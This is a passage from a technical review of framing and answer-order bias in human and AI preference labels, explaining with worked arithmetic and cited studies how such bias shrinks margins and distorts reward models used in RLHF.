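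Fifteen people and two pairs are too few to show how common such shifts are. The figures are also hard to reconcile. The reported spread implies that the two shifts were about 26 and 10 points, yet only about 13% of participants, or two people, moved by 15 points or more on either pair. A 26-point average would require those two to move almost the full length of the scale and the other 13 to move nearly 15 points each, all in the same direction.

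The survey also reworded the prompts being rated, but kept the question to raters the same. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "the detailed steps". A rater could reasonably find the second more dangerous.

Ghafouri and colleagues have better data from PluriHarms, an existing set of harm ratings by 100 people. They consider three pairs of its prompts equivalent, yet 16.7% of the paired ratings differ by more than 30 points. For two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average rating fell from 79.6 to 64.7, which looks like a framing effect. For two about security research, the average barely moved, from 48.2 to 49.3, although 22% of raters changed their rating by more than 30 points. Those individual changes could easily be noise. Nobody in PluriHarms rated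 the same prompt twice, so there is no baseline for how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same. That variation can be large. In another dataset, one person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found a more modest effect in an experiment with actual pairs. They showed people two paths of a vehicle across a map. Participants knew that each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. A path could be better because the vehicle had collected more points so far or because it had made better decisions. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with a question written to encourage one of these standards moved choices towards it, but the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Displaying each path's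 points, or how far its decisions fell short of the best ones, had a significant effect for both standards.

### Why swapping leaves framing in place

Suppose a judge's instructions happen to praise thoroughness, and this adds f to the log-odds of the longer answer. Let d be the longer answer's margin under the question the developer meant to ask. The log-odds that the longer answer wins are then:

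Longer answer first: d + f + b

Longer answer second: d + f − b

The average is d + f, because b cancels as before, but f moves with the answer and so does not cancel. The table shows the effect on a pair in which the longer answer is slightly worse, with d = −0.5 and b = 1.

| Wording | Longer answer wins when first | Longer answer wins when second | After averaging the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
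| As intended (f = 0) | 62% | 18% | 38% |
| Praises thoroughness (f = 2) | 92% | 62% | 82% |

With the intended wording, the more likely winner depends on the order of the answers, and averaging over both orders correctly favours the shorter answer. With the other wording, the longer answer is more likely to win in both orders. The flip rate falls from 58% to 40%, so a developer who relied on the swap test would think the change in wording had improved the judge.

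Wording can also change b, as when adding a tie option reversed which slot GPT-4o-mini favored. Averaging the two orders removes that change, but not any effect that follows an answer from one slot to the other. Tripathi and colleagues ran every direct comparison in both orders and combined the results, and style still changed the winner about 35% of the time.

Gondara and colleagues separate the two parts in the same way, by judging 500 answers against a fixed alternative in both orders. The part that follows the answer doesn't necessarily measure quality. Its correlation with GPT-4's quality scores was 0.44 for DeepSeek's model but only 0.10 for Nvidia's Nemotron. GPT-4's scores are an imperfect standard, but a correlation that low suggests that removing Nemotron's order bias would leave little useful signal.

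Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. Using stress among raters as their example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging removes independent, random effects but not a shift that pushes many verdicts in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis about stress, without data, but the statistical point also applies to a leading question that every rater sees.

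To detect f, a developer has to change the wording. Judging the same pairs under two wordings and subtracting one set of averaged log-odds from the other cancels d and shows how much f differs between the wordings, but not which wording is right. Answer slots and labels that can be swapped between answers are symmetric, so their midpoint is a natural zero, but a question about what makes an answer good has no such midpoint.

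### When is a framing an error?

Whether f is a bias depends on what the developer wanted to know. If the prompt asks for the more concise answer, shorter answers should win more often, and the change should be counted in d. The judges that rewarded an assertive tone when the prompt told them to assess only formatting were wrong by the prompt's standard. The models that called two unequal sums equal because the question contained the word "equal" were also wrong by that standard.

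The vehicle experiment is different because both questions are reasonable, since someone might want to know which path has earned more points or which shows better decisions. It would be a mistake to collect answers to one question and train a reward model as if they answered the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026) for the related view that modelling preferences is a form of survey design, in which the question is part of the measurement.

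Source labels are harder to classify. An "expert" label is evidence if it is true and the judge can't check the facts itself. If the task is to compare the quality of the writing, the label should make no difference. The 18-point effect in *The Judge Who Never Admits* shows that the labels influenced the judges, but not that every affected verdict was unreasonable.

A vague question causes a less visible problem. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading consistently and pass every repeat test, so their disagreement looks like a difference in values even though they are answering different questions.

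Developers can test for the clear errors by running the same pairs under several wordings they consider interchangeable. If the verdicts change more between wordings than between repeated identical calls, the judge is responding to something the developer considers irrelevant. If the developer decides after seeing the difference that one wording is closer to what they meant, they can use that one. They would then need to store the question with the verdict, because an ordinary preference record doesn't show whether two judges disagreed or were asked different questions.

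## How do order-biased labels enter preference data and change the reward model?

A labelling pipeline picks a request and two answers, puts one answer in each slot, and asks the judge which is better. The judge picks a slot, and the pipeline looks up which answer was in it. The pipeline then stores the request with the winning and losing answers, usually without recording which slot each was in.

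How much order bias harms the reward model depends mostly on how the pipeline ordered the answers in each pair. If the order was random, the bias pulls the reward model's scores closer together, but the better answer in each pair still gets most of the labels. If one model's answers appeared more often in the position the judge favours, the reward model can learn to prefer that model's writing style.

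### What pipelines do with the order

In an early study, Lee and colleagues measured the order bias in their judges as well as correcting for it. They had three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 compare pairs of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, the middle one on 21% and the smallest on 56%. On those pairs, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the middle and smallest models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. A team that switched from the largest model to a smaller one would have reversed the direction of its bias, probably without noticing.

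These rates were probably higher in the training data. Lee and colleagues measured them on pairs where a human rater was highly confident, but trained the reward model on the full set, which includes pairs that are harder to judge.

To correct for this, they averaged the judge's probabilities over the two orders. If a judge gives the first slot 0.9 both times, each answer gets 0.5, and the reward model learns to score the two equally. Such a pair takes two calls and gives the reward model very little information, but it doesn't favour the wrong answer. Even the smallest judge was usable this way. People preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the largest judge's labels.

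Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, also judged every pair in both orders, but averaged scores instead of probabilities. They collected nine answers to each request, some from the model they were training and related models, and some from other models such as GPT-4. GPT-3.5 judged each of the 36 resulting pairs twice. Because every answer appeared equally often in each position, no model could gain from its position.

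The labels were still poor, mainly for reasons other than order. In a sample, human checkers agreed with 58.6% of the labels that named a winner, but with only 48.1% of those on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. The judge tended to favor detail and style over correctness. When it checked the final answers against known solutions before judging, agreement on multiple-choice questions rose to 82.2%.

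More recent pipelines handle order in very different ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. Its AI judges saw the answers as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" in random order. The pipeline combined the judges' several verdicts on a pair, first within each model and then across models.

Combining several verdicts on the same pair tends to cancel the order bias if the pipeline draws the order separately for each call, but strengthens the bias if all the calls share one order. For example, with an order offset b of 1, a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 73% of the time, while a majority of three verdicts in the same order picks it 82% of the time.

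The same goes for human votes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators choose between "Report 1" and "Report 2", shown side by side, and the majority decides. Majority voting protects against one careless annotator, but it protects against a shared bias toward one side only if the annotators see the reports in different orders.

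Skywork also randomized response order only for the labels that its own judges made. The raw preference pairs came from more than 40 public sources, already stored as winners and losers. In the large-scale stage, the pipeline kept an old label without a new judgment if a reward model gave the same preference confidently enough. Any order bias in those labels stayed in the data, and the original response positions, which could have revealed it, were no longer recorded.

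For Nvidia's human-labeled dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators scored each pair of responses from −3 (Response 1 was much better) to 3 (Response 2 was much better). The published scores keep their sign, so anyone can check whether they favor one position on average. Wang and colleagues found an average of −0.003 over 40,476 pairs and concluded that position bias was low.

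That average combines leans in opposite directions. The coding pairs average −0.128, towards Response 1, while the general and multilingual pairs average 0.030 and 0.042, towards Response 2. The coding lean is small but almost certainly not chance, because it is six times the uncertainty of the average, which is about 0.02. Wang and colleagues compare the averages with the spread of individual scores, about two points, which makes them look negligible but doesn't test whether they are due to chance. The coding lean need not come from the annotators, though. As Wang and colleagues point out, some models' answers may have appeared in one slot more often.

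The annotators also wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, but these explanations are unlikely to expose an order effect. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

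Wu's own experiment suggests that raters would rarely catch the error either if a pipeline mixed up the slots when storing the winner. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and then had to justify their choices. On some trials, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked, and they noticed only 9% of the time.

Some developers train a reward model on each pair in both orders. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes this for a reward model that reads both answers together, trained partly on HelpSteer3 data. The extra copy stops the reward model from learning that one slot wins more often, but it doesn't correct the labels. The same answer is labeled the winner in both copies, so if a rater chose it because of its slot, the error is in the data twice. For a reward model that scores one answer at a time, the second copy is a duplicate.

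Other pipelines remove doubtful pairs or do without a judge. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers AI-generated music, keeps an AI label only if the same clip wins in both orders. For part of the data behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, the developers paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and always labelled the larger model's answer the winner. No judge compares the answers, so these labels can't have order bias. But the larger model also writes longer answers, so the labels favour length, much as a GPT judge does.

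### What a scalar reward model learns from random order

A scalar reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot represent the order offset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that standard training on such data moves the model's predicted chance that answer A beats answer B towards the share of labels that favour A, counting both orders together. If some set of scores reproduces this share for every pair, training with enough data finds it. Otherwise, training settles on the scores whose predictions come closest on average, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

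So the share is all that needs working out. With each order equally likely, it is

share of labels for A = ½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

where d is A's quality margin over B. In the earlier example with d = 0.5 and b = 1, A's win rates of 82% and 38% average to 59.8%, compared with 62.2% without order bias. Converted back into log-odds, 59.8% is a margin of about 0.40, so the reward model learns 0.40 where the judge's real margin was 0.5. This and the other figures derived from d and b below are arithmetic under the Bradley-Terry model with an order offset, not measurements.

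The formula can be rearranged to show what happens in general:

learned margin = d − ln[(1 + e^d cosh b) / (e^d + cosh b)]

Here cosh b is the average of e^b and e^(−b), which is 1 when there is no bias and grows with the bias in either direction. When A is better, the logarithm is positive, so the margin shrinks but stays above zero. The better answer therefore gets most of the labels in every pair, however biased the judge is. The margin shrinks by at most ln(cosh b), which is about 0.4 for b = 1 and 1.3 for b = 2, so clear-cut pairs lose a smaller share of their margin than close ones.

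The table also shows what share of an unbiased judge's labels, if swapped at random, would shrink the margin by the same amount.

| True margin d | Learned margin, b = 1 | Equivalent random swaps | Learned margin, b = 2 | Equivalent random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 10% | 0.21 | 28% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 9% | 0.45 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 5% | 1.05 | 18% |
| 3 | 2.61 | 2% | 1.83 | 10% |

An offset of 1 is realistic, since *BayesJudge* estimated an offset with a magnitude of about 1.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Averaging the probabilities from both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, gives the same 59.8% in the example. This removes the random variation from which order is shown, but not the shrinkage.

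Wu swapped the winner and loser in a random share of human preference records and trained two reward models on the result. The average margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for DeBERTa, a small model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for the larger Gemma-2-2B. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A team that tracks only accuracy could therefore easily miss the margin shrinkage that an offset of 1 would cause.

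Order bias affects close pairs most, and Wu also tested label errors concentrated in those pairs. Swapping the 30% of labels with the smallest margins changed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest margins. This doesn't show that order bias has as large an effect, because Wu reversed every label on the close pairs, whereas order bias can at worst make those labels random when response order is randomized.

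Because the shrinkage is uneven, the margins also stop adding up. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, so A is better than C by 2. With b = 2, the labels imply margins of 0.45, 0.45 and 1.05. No three scores can match all of these, because 0.45 + 0.45 is 0.90, not 1.05. If the three pairs appear equally often in the data, training puts adjacent scores about 0.50 apart, and the ranking is still right.

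Random order guarantees that the better answer wins most of the labels in each pair, but the reward model can still rank answers wrongly if the comparisons are uneven. Suppose P is better than a weak answer Z by 2.2, and Q is better than Z by 2.0. The judge compares Q with Z directly, but compares P and Z only with an answer halfway between them. With b = 2, P's two steps of 1.1 shrink to 0.50 each, which puts P 1.00 above Z, while Q ends up 1.05 above Z. The reward model therefore ranks Q over P even though P is better. This example needs a large offset and an awkward set of comparisons, and it leaves out how a real network applies what it learns from one answer to similar ones.

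### How many extra labels the bias costs

Smaller margins take more data to detect. We can calculate how much more using Fisher information, which measures how much one observation narrows down an unknown quantity. When two answers are equally good, one label from an unbiased judge carries 1/4 unit of information about d. For a judge with offset b, let s = σ(b)(1 − σ(b)), which is 1/4 when b is zero and falls as the bias grows. One label from this judge carries 4s² if the pipeline drops the order, and s if it records the order and the analyst knows b. Dividing 1/4 by either value gives the number of labels needed in that case to match one label from an unbiased judge.

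| Offset b | Order dropped | Order recorded, b known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 4.7 | about 800 | 28 |

The last row uses the offset size that *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries. A judge that biased is almost useless on close pairs if nobody records the presentation order.

Recording the order helps because a win from the second slot can be much stronger evidence of quality than a win from the first. When b is 2, for example, the first slot wins 88% of the time between equal answers. An analyst who knows the order can weight each win accordingly, but without it the two kinds of win look identical. Omitting the order loses the most information when the answers are equal in quality, and less as they get further apart.

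The analyst can estimate b and d together from labels collected with each pair shown in random order. *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) treats estimating b this way as an alternative to having each pair judged in both orders.

With few labels, estimating the bias can introduce more error than it removes. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested this on a simulated judge with no bias. A model with bias terms found 79% of the truly best items, while the plain Bradley-Terry model found 86%.

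None of this is possible once a pipeline has discarded the order in which responses were shown. Cai and colleagues created the data they needed by running 21 AI judges in both orders on three public collections, which produced about 410,000 verdicts. A pipeline that already assigns slots at random would need only one extra bit per label to record the order.

### When one source gets the better slot

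Order bias is much more harmful when an answer's position depends on its source. This could happen by accident, for example if a script always shows the current model's answer first and the new model's second.

Suppose answers from one source are slightly worse than the answers they are compared with (d = −0.5), and the first slot has an advantage of b = 1. An unbiased judge would prefer the answers from that source in 38% of comparisons.

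| How often the worse answer comes first | Share of labels it wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 51% |
| 100% | 62% |

When the worse answer is shown first in more than about 72% of comparisons, it wins most of the labels. Collecting more labels in the same way would only reinforce the wrong ranking in the reward model.

The reward model isn't given the order of the answers, but it can learn to recognise their source from their style. If one source always comes first, the log-odds that its answer is preferred are exactly d + b. A scalar reward model can match this perfectly by adding a bonus of b to every answer written in that source's style. The fit would not reveal the bias, and the model would also do well on held-out labels from the same pipeline. A scalar reward model can fit this data better than data with random order, where the margins between answers are not exactly additive.

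Reward models respond to this kind of style. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each text was of each of ten language models relative to the other nine, and checked whether five reward models' scores rose or fell with that typicality. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4 in absolute value. The study doesn't trace these preferences to the labelling, so slots are only one of many possible causes.

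Fixed slots have already confounded a study of bias. A 2026 paper titled *Judging the Judges* (not the earlier one by Shi and colleagues) tested whether AI judges prefer formatted answers. It always put the formatted answer in slot A, so a preference for formatting and a preference for slot A would have produced the same results. A revision added 50 pairs with the positions reversed to separate the two preferences. The original pairs were a test set, but a reward model trained on such pairs would have had no way to separate them either.

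Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, give a more general condition for when a judge's errors distort the reward. For each pair, the judge's chance of picking answer A minus a human's chance is multiplied by the difference between the answers in some feature that the reward model uses, such as length. If the average of this product over all pairs isn't zero, treating the judge's labels as human ones can pull the reward model away from human preferences. When equally good answers appear in random order, the errors favour a given source as often as they count against it, so the average is zero. When one source has the better position, the errors add up in its favour.

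Du and colleagues show that errors that cancel over a whole pool of pairs may no longer cancel in the subset that a pipeline selects for labelling. Even if the order is random across the pool, the selection can happen to pick more pairs with one source in front. Randomizing the order after selection avoids this.

Recording the order helps here too, but less when one source comes first in most of the pairs. Du and colleagues give a formula for how much information about human preferences remains when the analyst must estimate the judge's bias, b, from the same labels. If two sources are equally good and one comes first in a share f of the pairs, the labels provide a fraction 4f(1 − f) of the information they would provide if b were known. All of the information remains when f is 50%, three quarters at 75%, about a third at 90%, and none at 100%, because a better source and a bias toward its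 position would then produce the same labels.

Du and colleagues used the general version of this formula to choose which pairs to label. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 AI judges, their method reduced the resulting policy's estimated shortfall by 29.1% compared with a method that ignored the overlap between quality and judge bias. The test included many kinds of bias, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from accounting for order bias.

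### Favouring options by their place in a list

A scalar reward model scores one response at a time, so there is no first or second response, but it can still be sensitive to order within the text it reads. Fein and colleagues tested this with questions that list four possible answers in a sentence, such as "The answer is either Paris, Rome, Madrid or Vienna." The reward model scored each option as a reply, and the researchers checked whether the correct one scored highest. They ran every question once with the correct option first in the list and once with it last. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

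| Reward model | School maths | Academic subjects (MMLU) | Factual questions (PlausibleQA) | Mixed tasks (BigBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 37 | 19 | 13 | 24 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 18 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 24 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 8 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 4 | 3 | 10 | 21 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured the last option. The other four generally favoured the first, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a major reward model benchmark at the time. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, so a reward model can look almost neutral on one set of questions and be strongly biased on another.

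A second version of the test labelled the options A to D and also showed differences between positions. Its results are harder to interpret than those of the sentence version, which has no letters. Replies in the lettered version named the letter, as in "The answer is B", so a preference for a letter would look like a preference for a position.

Order-biased labels are probably not the main explanation. The three Skywork models shared a training pipeline but started from different language models. On the maths questions, the version built on Llama changed by 24 points and the similarly sized one built on Qwen by 8, so the starting model must matter a good deal. Most reward models are language models with a different final layer, so they inherit causal attention, which alone could make the order of a list matter. The shared training data may still have contributed to the lean in all three.

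Fein and colleagues removed part of the effect without retraining. They recorded the network's internal state at the end of each text, averaged it separately for cases with the correct option first and cases with it last, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the network's internal space, and they removed the part of the state along that direction before the model computed a score. DeBERTa's gap on the maths questions fell from 37 points to 9, but Skywork-Llama-8B's fell only from 24 to 19, and many of the smaller gaps barely changed. Average accuracy on a general benchmark dropped from 70.1% to 69.3%.

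Ordinary requests often contain lists like these, as when a user asks whether to learn Python, Java or Rust. Randomising which answer appears first during labelling doesn't affect this bias, because the list is in the request and stays the same when the answers are swapped.

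## What happens when the reward model reads both answers together?

A pairwise reward model takes the request and both answers as one input and outputs a verdict or a single score for the pair. Some are small networks that output a number, but many recent ones are language models that write out their reasoning before picking a winner. Reading both answers together lets the model compare them directly. It can also represent preferences that can't be captured by giving each answer its own score, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

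The drawback of reading both answers together is that the reward model can learn which position tends to win and then favor that position in every new pair. A scalar reward model never receives the order of the answers, so the judge's order bias can reach it only through the labels.

### Splitting a score into content and order

Let s(A, B) be the model's score with A in the first slot, where a positive score means that the model picks the first answer. Swapping the answers gives s(B, A). The two scores can be split into two parts:

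content part = ½ [s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

order part = ½ [s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

When the answers swap places, the content part changes sign and so still favours the same answer, while the order part stays the same and so favours the same slot. The model picks the same answer in both orders only if the content part is larger than the order part in absolute value.

Suppose the score is 1.5 with A first and 0.5 with B first. Both are positive, so the model picks whichever answer comes first. The content part is 0.5 in favour of A and the order part is 1, which matches the earlier example of a judge with d = 0.5 and b = 1. The split works for any scores, not only those from a Bradley-Terry model, and the order part can differ from pair to pair.

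The order of the answers during training affects what a pairwise model learns from that judge's labels. If the developer keeps the order that the judge saw, the model can match the judge exactly, with a score of d + b. It then inherits the whole offset but also keeps the full content margin of 0.5. If the developer reshuffles the answers first, the slot no longer predicts the label, so the data no longer favour an offset. The content part then shrinks to 0.40, as it does for a scalar model.

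In theory, then, a developer would do best to train the reward model on the answers in the order the judge saw them, and remove the effect of order afterwards. This conclusion comes from arithmetic rather than measurement, and the method requires a record of the order.

### An accuracy of 95% that was mostly order

Kirin's *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how far order can distort a reported result. Kirin trained a small network, the evaluator, to read the internal states of a language model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, and pick which of two replies a person had preferred. The language model's weights stayed fixed. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human comparisons. Kirin reported 95.2% accuracy in the first version of the paper and withdrew that figure in the third, from November 2026.

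Training had shown the replies in random order, but the test always put the preferred reply first. This is an easy mistake because preference datasets usually list the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test on all 8,552 pairs, the evaluator scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. It picked the first reply in both orders on 75.8% of pairs. Judged by the content part alone, it was right on 64.7% of pairs.

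The evaluator picked the same reply in both orders on about 24% of pairs and was right on 79% of those. On the pairs where its choice flipped with the order, the content part still favoured the preferred reply about 60% of the time.

The first version had included a check for order bias, but it could not detect a constant preference for one slot. Kirin swapped the replies on 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores in the two orders, close to the −1 that a model judging only content would give. However, adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose content contributes 1, 2 and −1 to the scores of three pairs, and order always adds 5. The scores are 6, 7 and 4 in one order and 4, 3 and 6 in the other. Their correlation is exactly −1, yet the model always picks the first slot because every score is positive.

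The correlation would have been further from −1 if the order part had varied a lot between pairs. It was −0.93 on the full test set, which implies that the order part varied only about a fifth as much as the content part, assuming the two were unrelated. So this evaluator added nearly the same offset to every pair, much like the single b in the simple model.

Kirin had also saved a copy of the evaluator after each of five passes through the training data.

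| Training passes | Accuracy, preferred reply first (%) | Accuracy, random order (%) | Accuracy of content part (%) | Average order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0 | 61.4 | 63.7 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9 | 57.1 | 64.7 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6 | 61.1 | 65.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 65.3 | −0.12 |

The first version reported the copy from the second pass, which was the most biased of the five, and credited its high score to a learning-rate schedule that had stopped training at the right time. Anyone who selects a model by its score on a fixed-order test risks making the same choice.

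Showing the two replies in random order during training didn't prevent the offset. It only ensures that an offset doesn't help, since a model that leans towards the first slot does worse whenever the preferred reply comes second. That probably explains why the offset had disappeared by the fourth pass, but Kirin doesn't explain why it arose, and the result comes from a single training run.

Kirin then tested whether reading the replies together was worth the risk. One new network scored each reply separately. The other read both but output only the content part, so it could not have an order offset. The network that read both scored 65.6% and the other 64.9%, a lead of 0.7 points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). Two further comparisons found no lead. These were small networks reading another model's internal states, so a large model that reasons about both answers may gain more. In Landesberg's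 experiment, for example, GPT-5 often chose correctly between answers it had scored equally when reading them separately.

### Order tests on other reward models

Order offsets also appear in much larger reward models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested five pairwise reward models on six benchmarks with the answers in each order. The table gives their accuracy on two instruction-following benchmarks.

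| Reward model | PPE-IFEval, order 1 (%) | PPE-IFEval, order 2 (%) | InfoBench, order 1 (%) | InfoBench, order 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 29.6 | 75.8 | 62.3 | 74.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen) | 54.8 | 50.4 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | 52.8 | 54.7 | 78.3 | 68.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.8 | 67.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 71.8 | 71.0 | 86.1 | 87.9 |

RRM-7B's accuracy on PPE-IFEval differs by 46 points between the two answer orders, so it must have changed its verdict on at least 46% of pairs. With the order mixed, it scored 51.0%, close to chance. It could barely distinguish the better answer, so its preference for one position decided many of the verdicts. On ordinary chat questions, where it was more accurate, the gap was only 8 points.

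The Qwen version of RM-R1-7B has a gap of only 4 points on PPE-IFEval, but it performed near chance there, so its verdicts may well have flipped often in both directions.

Xu and colleagues' Rubric-ARM first writes a list of criteria for the request, then judges the answers against it. Its scores varied least with the order of the answers, by 1.3 points on average over the six benchmarks, compared with 2.5 for the similar Rubric-RM and 22.1 for RRM-7B. The difference between 1.3 and 2.5 is too small to mean much. On one benchmark, RRM-7B scored higher with mixed order than with either fixed order, and the size of the gap suggests that chance alone can move these scores by several points.

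Xu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability partly to shuffling the order of the answers during training. They don't test a version trained without shuffling, and the five models differ in many other ways. Kirin's evaluator also trained on shuffled pairs and still picked the answer in the first slot most of the time, so shuffling can't be the whole explanation.

Reward models for video have the same problem. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models that compare the visual quality of two videos. On the paper's own benchmark, an existing model called UniRM flipped its verdict on 29.9% of pairs. The paper's new models flipped on 16.4% when answering directly and 21.1% when writing out their reasoning first. On another group's benchmark, all three models flipped on between 10.4% and 10.8% of pairs, so the new models' advantage didn't carry over. Writing out the reasoning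 didn't make the verdicts more stable.

*ParaPairAudioBench* (2026) reports that SpeechJudge was 29.4 points more accurate on average when the correct recording came second. SpeechJudge was trained mainly to assess how natural speech sounds overall, while the benchmark covers specific qualities of the voice. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) found that most judges favoured the first of two mathematical proofs, but RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B, a model trained for judging, favoured the second.

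Some image reward models can read several candidates at once, and a clearly worse candidate can then also affect which one wins. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave UnifiedReward-qwen-7B three good images and a fourth that was clearly worse. They tried up to fifty different worse images as the fourth in each set. In 46.4% of sets, the winner depended on which worse image was present. When they instead used fifty near-identical copies of a single worse image, the winner changed in 17.6% of sets, which gives a baseline for noise.

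Showing the model only two images at a time, in both orders, and combining the results reduced the difference from 28.9 points to 0.4. For another judge that read all the images together, averaging over orders still left a difference of 24.7 points.

### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

Many pairwise reward models are trained by reinforcement learning on pairs whose better answer is known. The model writes its reasoning and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict is right. Training with the answers in random order seems to discourage the model from favoring one position when it can tell which answer is better, but not when it can't. In those cases, always picking the first answer is right half the time, the same as guessing.

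In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and reward the model only if it is right in both. A model that always picks the first slot therefore gets no reward, while one that guesses at random gets it a quarter of the time. The table shows how often a judge would get each kind of reward under the Bradley-Terry model, assuming its two verdicts are independent.

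| Order offset b | d = 0, each verdict rewarded | d = 0, both must be right | d = 1, each verdict rewarded | d = 1, both must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 73% | 53% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 69% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 61% | 26% |
| 4 | 50% | 2% | 52% | 5% |

When the model sees no difference between the answers (d = 0), rewarding each verdict separately gives it no incentive to reduce its offset. Rewarding it only when both verdicts are right does, and this also gives a stronger incentive than separate rewards when one answer is visibly better.

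The reward must depend on being right as well as consistent, since a model can be consistently wrong. *FormalRewardBench* has an extreme example in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 98.4% agreement between the two orders and 0% accuracy. (A judge that picked the wrong proof so reliably would be perfect if its verdicts were reversed, so an error in reading its output seems more likely than a real preference for wrong proofs.)

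If order bias caused a wrong label, this reward would train the model to repeat the error in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by constructing pairs in which the worse answer is known. For maths problems, that answer reaches the wrong result. For chat requests, a model writes it in response to an altered version of the request.

The J1 paper tests its judge on two benchmarks that count a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders, so pure guessing would score 25%. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same data with DPO.

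| Model | JudgeBench (%) | FollowBenchEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no judge training | 32.3 | 30.2 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 30.2 | 45.3 |
| J1 8B | 42.0 | 48.3 |
| Llama 70B, no judge training | 48.6 | 52.2 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6 | 65.4 |
| J1 70B | 60.0 | 69.3 |

J1 does best at both sizes. This measure rises both when a model gets better at recognising good answers and when it becomes less sensitive to order, so the scores don't separate the two. The comparison is also between whole training methods, so it doesn't show how much the reward for being right in both orders contributed.

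Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that reads and scores one answer at a time. It still learns from pairwise labels, because it earns a reward when the better answer of a pair gets the higher score. Since it never reads the two answers together, it can't favor one for coming first or second.

*ConsistRM* (2026) instead uses a form of self-training based on the consistency of the model's own outputs. This method raised scores for accuracy in both orders by 1.4 to 5.3 points.

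### Correcting the balance during training

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pairwise reward model for creative writing that came to favor answers in one position even though its training data was perfectly balanced. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs in both orders, and it gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept the 500 pairs that Claude judged correctly in both orders and trained their model on its reasoning for each order.

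Every winner therefore appeared once in each slot, and every verdict in the data was correct. The trained model still favoured the second slot, even though Claude, its teacher, favoured the first. So the model can't simply have copied Claude's bias, and cleaning the labels wasn't enough to prevent a position bias. Jia and colleagues don't identify the cause.

The reward model was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct verdict separately. The average share of verdicts favoring the answer shown first moved to about 50% without any specific correction for order bias. The share still varied from batch to batch, and that variation did not shrink during training.

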